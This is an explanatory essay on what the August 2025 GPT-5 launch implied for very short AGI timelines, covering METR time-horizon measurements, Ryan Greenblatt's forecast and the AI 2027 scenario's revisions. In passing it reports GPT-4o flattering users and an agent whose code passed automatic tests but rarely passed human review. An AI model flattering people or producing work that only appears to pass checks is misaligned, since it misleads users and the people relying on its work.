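# The August 2025 launch of GPT-5 as evidence against very short AI timelines

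## What forecasters expected before GPT-5

GPT-5 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. People had been waiting for it since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and many found it a smaller step than they had expected from the name. Some took it as evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, would arrive. A single product launch is evidence about that date only when compared with earlier predictions. If AGI were two years away, the next major model would probably be very good, so a model that is only good makes the two-year forecast somewhat less likely.

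In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another named milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters give probabilities by date and summarise them with a median, the date by which they think the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. In February 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave AI a 25% chance of automating AI research and development within four years and a 50% chance within eight, so his median was early 2033. Very short timelines put the milestone within about three years, which in 2025 meant by 2027 or 2028. The AI company Anthropic had a very short timeline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the company's prediction as failed if AI clearly cannot do all or virtually all of AI research and development by the start of July 2027.

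### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the argument over GPT-5 relied on a single measure, the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and paid skilled professionals to do them while being timed. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data between formats took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded,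 or the researchers' own estimate for the 21 tasks with no usable successful attempt. AI agents then try each task about eight times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail.

For every model the researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The curve reaches 0.8, which gives the 80% horizon, when β · (log h − log t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A steeper curve therefore puts the two horizons closer together. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. *Is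 there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that, on the long-run trend, models will succeed 80% of the time at a given task about 14 months after they succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI works alone. It also doesn't mean that an AI can do whatever an office worker does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones.

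The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. From GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to the spring of 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Models from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a steeper line, with a doubling time of roughly four months, but the first version of the paper had only six such models. However, o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, was well above the long-run line, by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

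Forecasts depended heavily on whether one expected AI time horizons to double every seven months or every four. METR's early figure for o3 was about 1.5 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about 111 times longer, or 6.8 doublings. Those doublings would take until the spring of 2029 at seven months each, or until the summer of 2027 at four. Errors in the level matter much less. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would shift arrival dates by only about two years. A month-long horizon on software tasks is still not AGI, but a very short timeline more or less required four-month doublings or faster. Calling a model "on trend" therefore means little without specifying which trend.

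The steep line had a weakness that nobody had measured at the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the 2024 models had horizons in that easier range. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was at about 6 minutes, and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 29. Given this finding, doublings should have slowed after o3, but any slowdown was brief. METR's 2026 update, which included more long tasks, confirmed that horizons had grown much faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling rate (*METR time horizons now 10x/year*).

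### Why fast progress in 2025 seemed plausible

After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, there were decent reasons to expect unusually fast progress in 2025. The main one was that companies had room to scale up reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, such as code that passes tests. They were still using little computing power for RL compared with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, so they could multiply the amount several times over before cost became a constraint. OpenAI also seemed to have concentrated on problems that a model answers in one go, and to have hardly tried RL on agentic software engineering, where the model works through many steps in a real codebase. Pretraining might also still bring gains. Larger runs had disappointed, but perhaps for accidental reasons, and a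 successful one could come at any time.

The best-known very short timeline rested on similar reasoning. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, co-author Eli Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things except long chains of action. Kokotajlo also thought that companies had barely scaled up training for those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. In the story, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and the resulting feedback loop leads to superintelligence by early 2028.

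The year in the title has caused some confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, while his median had already moved back to 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because many later years, each fairly unlikely, together add up to a large probability. Kokotajlo's co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was about 2031, and METR's trend had helped to bring it forward from the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the scenario as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

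The early part of *AI 2027* matters more for judging GPT-5 than the ending does, and it has agents improving only gradually through 2025 and 2026. In the scenario, mid-2025 agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. A modest model in August 2025 therefore could not refute the scenario and could only show that this gradual progress was running late.

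Some people doubted the RL argument from the start. Kwa and colleagues thought that training for agency would more likely than not speed up the trend, but they acknowledged that the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost from easy improvements. In the discussion thread *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one participant guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can easily use for RL, but would keep doubling every seven months on more realistic work. If that was right, even a model that matched the faster trend would make AGI seem closer than it was.

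By July 2025 Greenblatt had already lost some confidence that progress would be fast that year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat below what the RL argument had led him to expect, and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering. Pretraining had not produced a visible leap either. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI launched in February, had no built-in step-by-step reasoning, so it was a fair test of what further pretraining could do. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that it already lagged competitors at launch. A more skeptical commenter on Greenblatt's forecast had once given AGI a double-digit percentage chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, but now thought that applying existing resources to RL for software was unlikely to be enough. The commenter thought a new breakthrough might still lead to AGI,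 and put the chance of one at perhaps 8% a year.

### What OpenAI had said about GPT-5

OpenAI's own plan for GPT-5 was more modest than the name suggested. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted a roadmap on 12 February 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It described GPT-5 as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3" and said the system would determine automatically when to think for a long time. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) emphasised the promised end of the "hated" menu from which users had to pick a model. This was a sensible product plan, but it did not commit OpenAI to any particular leap in ability.

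Altman also raised expectations. Beebom's *Sam Altman Finally Opens up About GPT-5; Says It's Coming Soon* reported him saying that he would not be smarter than GPT-5. Shortly before the launch, he lowered them. OpenAI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with an unreleased general-purpose model, and Altman wrote that he wanted "to set accurate expectations" and that the company did not plan to release anything at that level for many months. A reader who quoted the post on Redwood Research's blog concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had in-house. If so, a disappointing GPT-5 would be weaker evidence about the state of the art.

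### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt was one of the few people who made a numerical forecast for GPT-5 and also wrote down what he would conclude if the result surprised him. He did both in a post he wrote when he expected the release within about three weeks.

He took o3's horizon as 1.5 hours. GPT-5 would come about four months after o3, enough time for one doubling on the steeper 2024–2025 trend, which gave 3 hours. He lowered this to a median of 2.75 hours because early reports about GPT-5 were unexciting, Opus 4 had underperformed, the trend was hard to keep up with, and METR's tasks might understate longer horizons. He called his confidence interval pretty wide.

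The starting point was also uncertain. Greenblatt first wrote 3.5 hours because he misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours, then corrected the mistake. The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues gives o3's horizon as 110 minutes, which doubles to 3 hours 40 minutes.

He thought a horizon above 6 hours, two doublings from o3 instead of one, would mean that software progress in 2025 had been relatively fast and possibly very fast, and that one would naively expect this to continue. He considered such a result plausible but unlikely, and wanted to see it on several measures, not just METR's. A result below trend would make a "pretty strong" case against fast progress in 2025 and 2026, at least through RL on software engineering.

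The launch could reveal a big jump, since a model with a six-hour horizon would have been hard to miss, but it was poorly suited to telling the two trends apart. Starting from o3, four months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 2 hours 14 minutes, only 46 minutes short of the steeper trend. Greenblatt noted that the difference between a 2-hour and a 3-hour horizon is hard to measure, and METR's eventual figure for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, fell inside that range.

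Why should the absence of a jump count for anything, if Greenblatt had not expected one? The answer is a rule of probability that goes by the name of conservation of expected evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that AGI comes early, and E the observation of a large jump. Then

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

A forecaster's present probability is the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see it has to lower it, or the average would not come out right. The size of the drop follows from the same equation:

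P(H) − P(H | not E) = [P(E) / P(not E)] · [P(H | E) − P(H)]

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives early AGI a 15% chance and would raise that to 35% after seeing a big jump. If they thought the jump had a 10% chance, they should drop to about 13% when it doesn't happen. If they thought it had a 30% chance, they should drop to about 6%. If they thought it had a 2% chance, they should drop by less than half a percentage point. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of the launch and rightly change their minds by very different amounts, and those who had thought a big jump quite likely should revise the most.

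Greenblatt counted himself partly among them. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance of early automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had considered "pretty plausible". He also saw a reasonable case that the chance of full automation of AI research and development by 2033 had perhaps risen, because the year's evidence gave more confidence in extrapolating METR's trend at a fairly fast rate. He did not think this outweighed the downward updates.

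## The launch and the dispute over what it showed

OpenAI presented GPT-5 both as a product for everyone and as progress towards AGI. At a briefing the day before the launch, Sam Altman said that using it felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" and called it a "significant step" towards AGI (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". About 700 million people used ChatGPT every week, and those on the free plan got a reasoning model for the first time.

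### The release and its faults

The name GPT-5 covered several models. A fast one answered most questions, GPT-5-Thinking reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-5-Pro, available to people paying $200 a month, reasoned for even longer. In ChatGPT, a router, software that judges how hard a question is, chose between the fast model and the thinking one. The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

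Many people therefore judged GPT-5 by its weakest version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an August post in his AI newsletter, found the fast model not much better than GPT-4o, its predecessor in ChatGPT, except in personality. He considered GPT-5-Thinking a substantial upgrade over o3, but most users had little experience with o3 or other reasoning models. By Altman's figures, the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose with GPT-5 from less than 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the $20 plan. The people who found the improvement small were mostly those who already knew the reasoning models well.

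OpenAI also withdrew its older models, including GPT-4o. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that within days more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back. Many missed its warm, encouraging tone. GPT-5 was less warm because OpenAI had trained it to flatter users less. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and brought back the menu of models that GPT-5 was meant to replace.

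The launch presentation was careless too. Viewers spotted faulty charts, including one about deceptive behaviour that seemed to show the wrong number. A game in the first demonstration let the player keep jumping in mid-air forever, and an explanation of how wings produce lift repeated a well-known mistake. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* quotes Altman conceding that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things". These mistakes are decent evidence about how carefully OpenAI works, but very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

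### Why the step looked small

GPT-3.5 was the only notable model OpenAI released between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and much of the improvement had already come from o1 and o3, which used reasoning before answering. Dean Ball, who had just left a White House job in AI policy, thought frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz quoted him in a follow-up post, *The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*.

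In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1. Transformer suggested giving it to o3. With either choice, the AI available in August 2025 would have been the same, but people would probably have been much less disappointed.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 differently from earlier versions. Each of those had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI, estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage that includes RL.

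That estimate leaves out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale up post-training productively.

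Altman blamed a shortage of chips. He said OpenAI could have made another giant model but would then have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it. The company instead decided to "try to optimize for inference cost", meaning the cost of running a model after training. One OpenAI employee advertised GPT-5 as more than five times cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus.

GPT-5 couldn't show what a much larger pretraining run would have achieved, because OpenAI didn't do one. The decision not to was still informative. Mowshowitz pointed out that conservation of expected evidence applies to OpenAI's choices as well as to the model's scores. But forecasters who had taken Altman's February roadmap seriously had less to learn from the decision.

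### The time-horizon result

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The user tdko posted the details on the forum LessWrong. The 95% confidence interval was 1 to 4.5 hours, and the point estimates for o3 and Grok 4, the previous best model, were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes (8 to 65), compared with 20 minutes for o3.

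In practice, a horizon of this length reflects uneven performance across tasks. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's headline result was 28 minutes short of the 2.75 hours Ryan Greenblatt had forecast. Some of its failures were spurious, though, because certain tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. A commenter in tdko's thread gave the horizon without spurious failures as 161 minutes, 4 minutes below Greenblatt's number. In a later check, METR dropped seven problem tasks and found that GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, which would make it almost three hours. These corrections deserve some suspicion because researchers who inspect only failed runs will find undeserved failures and miss undeserved successes.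 METR called the procedure highly biased for that reason. It would also be unfair to compare a corrected GPT-5 with an uncorrected o3. Greenblatt's forecast was about right with or without the corrections.

How fast was progress from o3 to GPT-5? OpenAI released them 113 days apart, and the horizon went from 92 minutes to 137, so the implied doubling time is

113 / log₂(137 / 92) = 113 / 0.574 ≈ 197 days

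This is close to the long-run figure of 207 days and much slower than the four months of the steeper 2024–2025 trend. But the answer depends heavily on the exact horizon:

| GPT-5's horizon | Implied doubling time from o3 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour (low end of the interval) | none: the horizon shrank |
| 2 h 17 min (headline result) | 197 days |
| 2 h 41 min (without spurious failures) | 140 days |
| 2 h 45 min (Greenblatt's forecast) | 134 days |
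| 4 h 30 min (high end of the interval) | 73 days |

The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it holds o3's horizon fixed. Both models attempted much the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of tasks would push both horizons in the same direction. But METR (2026) says that even relative comparisons have error bars only a bit smaller than the usual factor of two in each direction, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A comparison of two models therefore cannot distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

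A model's position on the chart depends on its predecessor's position as well as on the rate of improvement between them. Because o3 was already well above the long-run line, a successor that improved at only the long-run rate would also be above it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August accordingly noted that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

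GPT-5 did well on other tests but did not stand out. Wildeford noted that it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified in independent testing and did not beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Its gain on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, was about what the trend predicted. Wildeford had forecast that GPT-5's time horizon would be 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours.

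GPT-5's 80% horizon was harder to reconcile with one very short timeline. tdko thought it was strong evidence against the graph published with *AI 2027*, where one curve rose to 4 hours by the end of 2025, more than nine times GPT-5's figure. GPT-5 also scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, well short of the scenario's 85%. One of the forecasters behind the graph agreed that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*, but offered a fair defence of the model, replying that the curve was a simplified version of it and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full version's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

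### How much should timelines have moved?

Because the big jump had not come, Mowshowitz considered GPT-5 "strong evidence against very rapid scenarios in particular" but weak evidence for slower progress in general. He thought forecasters should assign a good deal less probability to the earliest dates, but that many people were overreacting, often because the launch seemed to confirm what they already believed.

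He also thought that GPT-5's main improvement over o3 was that it made things up less often, and that this might account for its whole gain in time horizon on METR's chart. A company can remove such errors only once, so this kind of improvement is a weaker sign of future progress than a gain in underlying ability. The 80% horizon fits this explanation poorly. Fewer errors should help most where the standard of reliability is higher, but the 80% horizon rose proportionally less than the 50% horizon.

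Wildeford argued that if RL could bring the very fast progress that some had expected after o3, GPT-5 should have leapt ahead. He wrote that the missing leap ruled out rapid RL scaling. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one product that OpenAI had optimised for cost, especially when the company had a stronger reasoning model in-house. His later wording, that the missing leap "weighs strongly against" the hypothesis, is easier to defend. He left his median forecast for AGI, a term he did not define, at 2033.

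A reader pointed out that even a result exactly on trend should move a forecaster's median date for AGI slightly later. These forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. An on-trend result narrows the range, and if the mean stays the same, the median moves towards it. The reader thought the effect might be very small.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in an analysis reproduced by Mowshowitz that timelines should lengthen appreciably only if pretraining had stopped yielding gains and AGI needed more of it. Even if GPT-5 lacked a larger base model, the model that comes out of pretraining, the next scale-up might just be taking longer to get right, or customers might not need a bigger model enough to pay for it. AGI might require better base models, or enough RL on existing ones might suffice. Hobbhahn expected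 most progress to come from RL, and so made only a tiny update towards later dates.

This is a useful division of the problem, but it slightly understates the evidence against short timelines. If AGI needs better base models and the next one is late, AGI will probably be late too, whether or not progress has hit a wall. And people who were counting on RL still had to explain why more of it had not produced the jump that Wildeford was looking for. Neither point justifies a large change in a 2033 median, but both matter more to someone who had expected AGI by 2027, because a lost year is a large part of the time remaining.

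### "Effectively proven wrong"

Others drew much stronger conclusions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argued in the *New York Times* that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", as Transformer reported.

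Newport argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI made them bigger and pretrained them on more text, but that this approach began to bring diminishing returns some time after GPT-4. AI companies then turned to post-training, which he compares to souping up a car after failing to build a faster one. He says the new methods raised scores on particular tasks without bringing the broad leaps of earlier generations. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones.

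Some of METR's research supported the point about usefulness. In a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. METR also ran an agent on a few of the trial's tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. If that gap persisted, the time horizon could rise steadily while progress towards AI that does real jobs remained rather slow. The clustering that Sacks described is also some evidence against a scenario in which one company pulls away from the others by using its AI to improve its AI.

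The main reply was that GPT-5 could not show that scaling had failed, because OpenAI had not scaled it up in the relevant sense. Marcus answered that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had stopped scaling altogether, this suggested the company itself knew the returns were diminishing. His second point has some force, because a company that expected a giant model to be spectacular would probably have tried harder to build one. But Epoch AI's explanation, that post-training was the better use of compute at the time, also accounts for the decision, as does Altman's chip shortage. GPT-5 was reasonable evidence that larger pretraining runs were a poor use of OpenAI's resources in 2025, but not that they no longer worked or that other methods would soon stop producing improvements.

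GPT-5 was also on trend, and continuing either version of that trend would give AI systems month-long time horizons before the end of the decade. One might reasonably doubt that the trend will continue, or that time horizons measure the right thing, but GPT-5's staying on trend is hardly a reason for either doubt. A stall in chatbots could also hide progress elsewhere. Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, said that chatbots were starting to top out while the automation of AI research was steadily improving, and warned that outsiders might find that improvement hard to see. Mowshowitz included the remark in his August post.

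The disagreement about dates was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. When Wildeford asked Marcus about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus replied that 4 still seemed "awfully unlikely" but that they might agree on 8 to 15. Mowshowitz took this to imply a median of around 2036, which he called still extremely soon for something so important. Krishnan gave no dates. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 did show something about what OpenAI was working on, but simply wrong if it meant the several years that matter to policy.

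### Opinion in Washington

Mowshowitz worried that the bad launch would mislead the government. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a good reasoning model that was still well behind the frontier, and many people had concluded that China had caught up. *The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* argues that similar forces now worked against OpenAI. In both cases, a story about momentum spread faster than careful testing. People had underestimated R1's cost and now overestimated GPT-5's. R1 came with a pleasant app that went viral, while GPT-5 came with usage limits and a broken router, and the complaints went viral.

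The evidence that opinion in Washington changed is mostly anecdotal. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, reported that many people there who barely used AI were asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". The *Financial Times* cited analysts who thought that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models around the world. Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5 gave Sacks and others in the administration a talking point but did not change their policy, because they had already been pursuing market share for months. *Transformer* warned that officials might nonetheless feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI.

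On 9 September Mowshowitz published a rebuttal of the claim that imminent AGI had been disproved. He did not retract his August reading. He was willing to treat full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible and would have bet against 2027 at long odds, though he did not rule it out. If pressed, he would give 2031 as his median for a typical definition of AGI, but he held that number loosely and thought medians from 2028 to 2040 or later were defensible.

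Anthropic had not changed its forecast. On 31 August its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that things were still "pretty well on track" for AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which companies could build by the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027. That definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A cheap model from a competitor was perhaps not much reason for Anthropic to change its mind about its own research. Mowshowitz was still surprised that Anthropic's own record of predictions had not changed Clark's view. In March Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40%.

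## How forecasts and markets moved, August 2025 to January 2026

Ryan Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog on 20 August that he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

The early date lost much more than the later one. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, show this better than percentage points do:

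| Full automation by the start of | Old chance | New chance | Old odds | New odds | New odds ÷ old odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 2033 | 50% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column shows how well the evidence fits each possibility. Greenblatt in effect judged what he had seen in 2025 to be about half as likely if full automation comes by 2029 as if it comes later. He took ten percentage points away from the years before 2029 and moved half of them to the years 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%, and the other half to later years.

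### Greenblatt's reasoning

Greenblatt had thought that a fast 2025 might bring a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August and nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that time horizons still doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, about every 135 days compared with every 185. But he noted that o3 might account for all of this acceleration, and that progress since then might be back near the long-run rate.

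He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Two working weeks, or 80 hours, is 35 times GPT-5's horizon, or 5.1 doublings. At that rate, the doublings would take about 870 days, so around the start of 2028 models would succeed at two-week tasks half the time.

Greenblatt was more interested in when models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, since he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at about that point. GPT-5 had reached that success rate on 25-minute tasks. A working month is 400 times longer, or 8.6 doublings, which would take four years at 170 days per doubling. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance.

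Greenblatt's median for the step from month-long benchmark tasks to full automation of research engineering was around two years. Going from there to automating all of AI research and development might take another 3 to 18 months. Adding these gaps to August 2029 gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. His median was a little later, which is reasonable because each step can run late by more than it can finish early.

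Greenblatt was not very confident about extrapolating the trend four years ahead, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of that period and time horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially. But he now thought most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 involved a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

One reader suggested that Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that he had used the release as an occasion to write up his views on the whole year. GPT-5 had come close to his forecast, so it could not have surprised him much. He updated mainly because eight months had passed without a very large jump from any company.

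His reliance on METR's data is easier to criticise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post called it the best data available for extrapolation, but said it was "only one data set" and might not mean what people thought. Another agreed with the direction of the update but suspected that software engineering would be surprisingly easy to automate once companies could turn huge numbers of GitHub issues into training exercises. In that case, companies had been short of training data rather than computing power, and progress might still be fast.

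In the autumn, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, a more demanding milestone than his own. Writing for Redwood Research, he estimated what would have to happen first by shortening the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length. By March 2026, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks inside an AI company that take a person a day. By June it would have to complete most two-week tasks, by September most tasks that take many months, and by December all of research engineering. METR's trend implied that AI would reach 16-hour tasks at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt thought METR's tasks were easier than a company's own. A big enough breakthrough could close the gap, but he thought those came about once a decade.

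### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* also moved their forecasts to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
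| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | no new forecast | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | no new forecast |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

A year on its own means the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months and Lifland's by about three and a half. Lifland's last change moved the median half a year earlier.

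GPT-5 does not explain all of this shift. Lifland's first two-year move came in July, before the launch, after he and his colleagues had corrected their forecasting model and METR's trial had provided new evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. His second two-year move, in November, followed early results from a replacement model. Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the group had originally failed to account for improvements to AI getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Including this made their forecast dates one to two years later. That was a good reason to change the forecast, but it was unrelated to any particular release.

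Kokotajlo's move in August is the one most likely to have been influenced by GPT-5. He announced his new median after a conversation with Greenblatt and said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's post. But that post was mostly about the year as a whole, so GPT-5 probably accounts for only part of the change. Kokotajlo had already moved from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much work remains between doing well on benchmarks and doing the real job. He suspected, though, that the slowdown in pretraining had made him more willing to believe that argument.

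Newspapers made the changes look larger than they were. In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared 2027, the year the forecasters had once thought most likely, with the new model's output at its median settings. Those settings were Lifland's, but the articles treated the result as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project later changed the default on its website to Kokotajlo's settings.

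### Did GPT-5 refute the curve in *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt still disagreed about whether time horizons would soon grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that this would make doublings average 85 days, half his figure of 170, until models reached month-long tasks at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo gave it about 35%.

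Small differences between doublings add up. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes 150 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for any number of doublings, n, is

150 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

which never exceeds 1,500 days, however long the horizon becomes. At a steady 150 days, 20 doublings would take 3,000 days. But the first four take 516 days instead of 600, a difference that a few noisy measurements could easily hide.

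The argument for superexponential growth is that someone who can manage a project lasting several months already has most of the skills for one lasting several years. Greenblatt accepted this for people but expected AI to reach that kind of generality later than people do, and he thought a plain exponential still fitted the data well. RL also gets harder as tasks get longer, because a model may need weeks or months to finish one attempt, and this works against superexponential growth.

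The disputed superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* graph was clearly wrong. It predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. Reaching that from GPT-5's horizon would have taken 3.3 doublings in under five months, or one every 45 days.

One of the forecasters plotted the full forecasting model's simulated paths to support the defence that it had done better than this simplified curve. The plot included only paths on which growth was superexponential and a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. GPT-5 was not far from the central path. Fixing a mistake in how the forecasting model handled AI's contribution to research made the paths fit earlier AI models much better and GPT-5 slightly worse.

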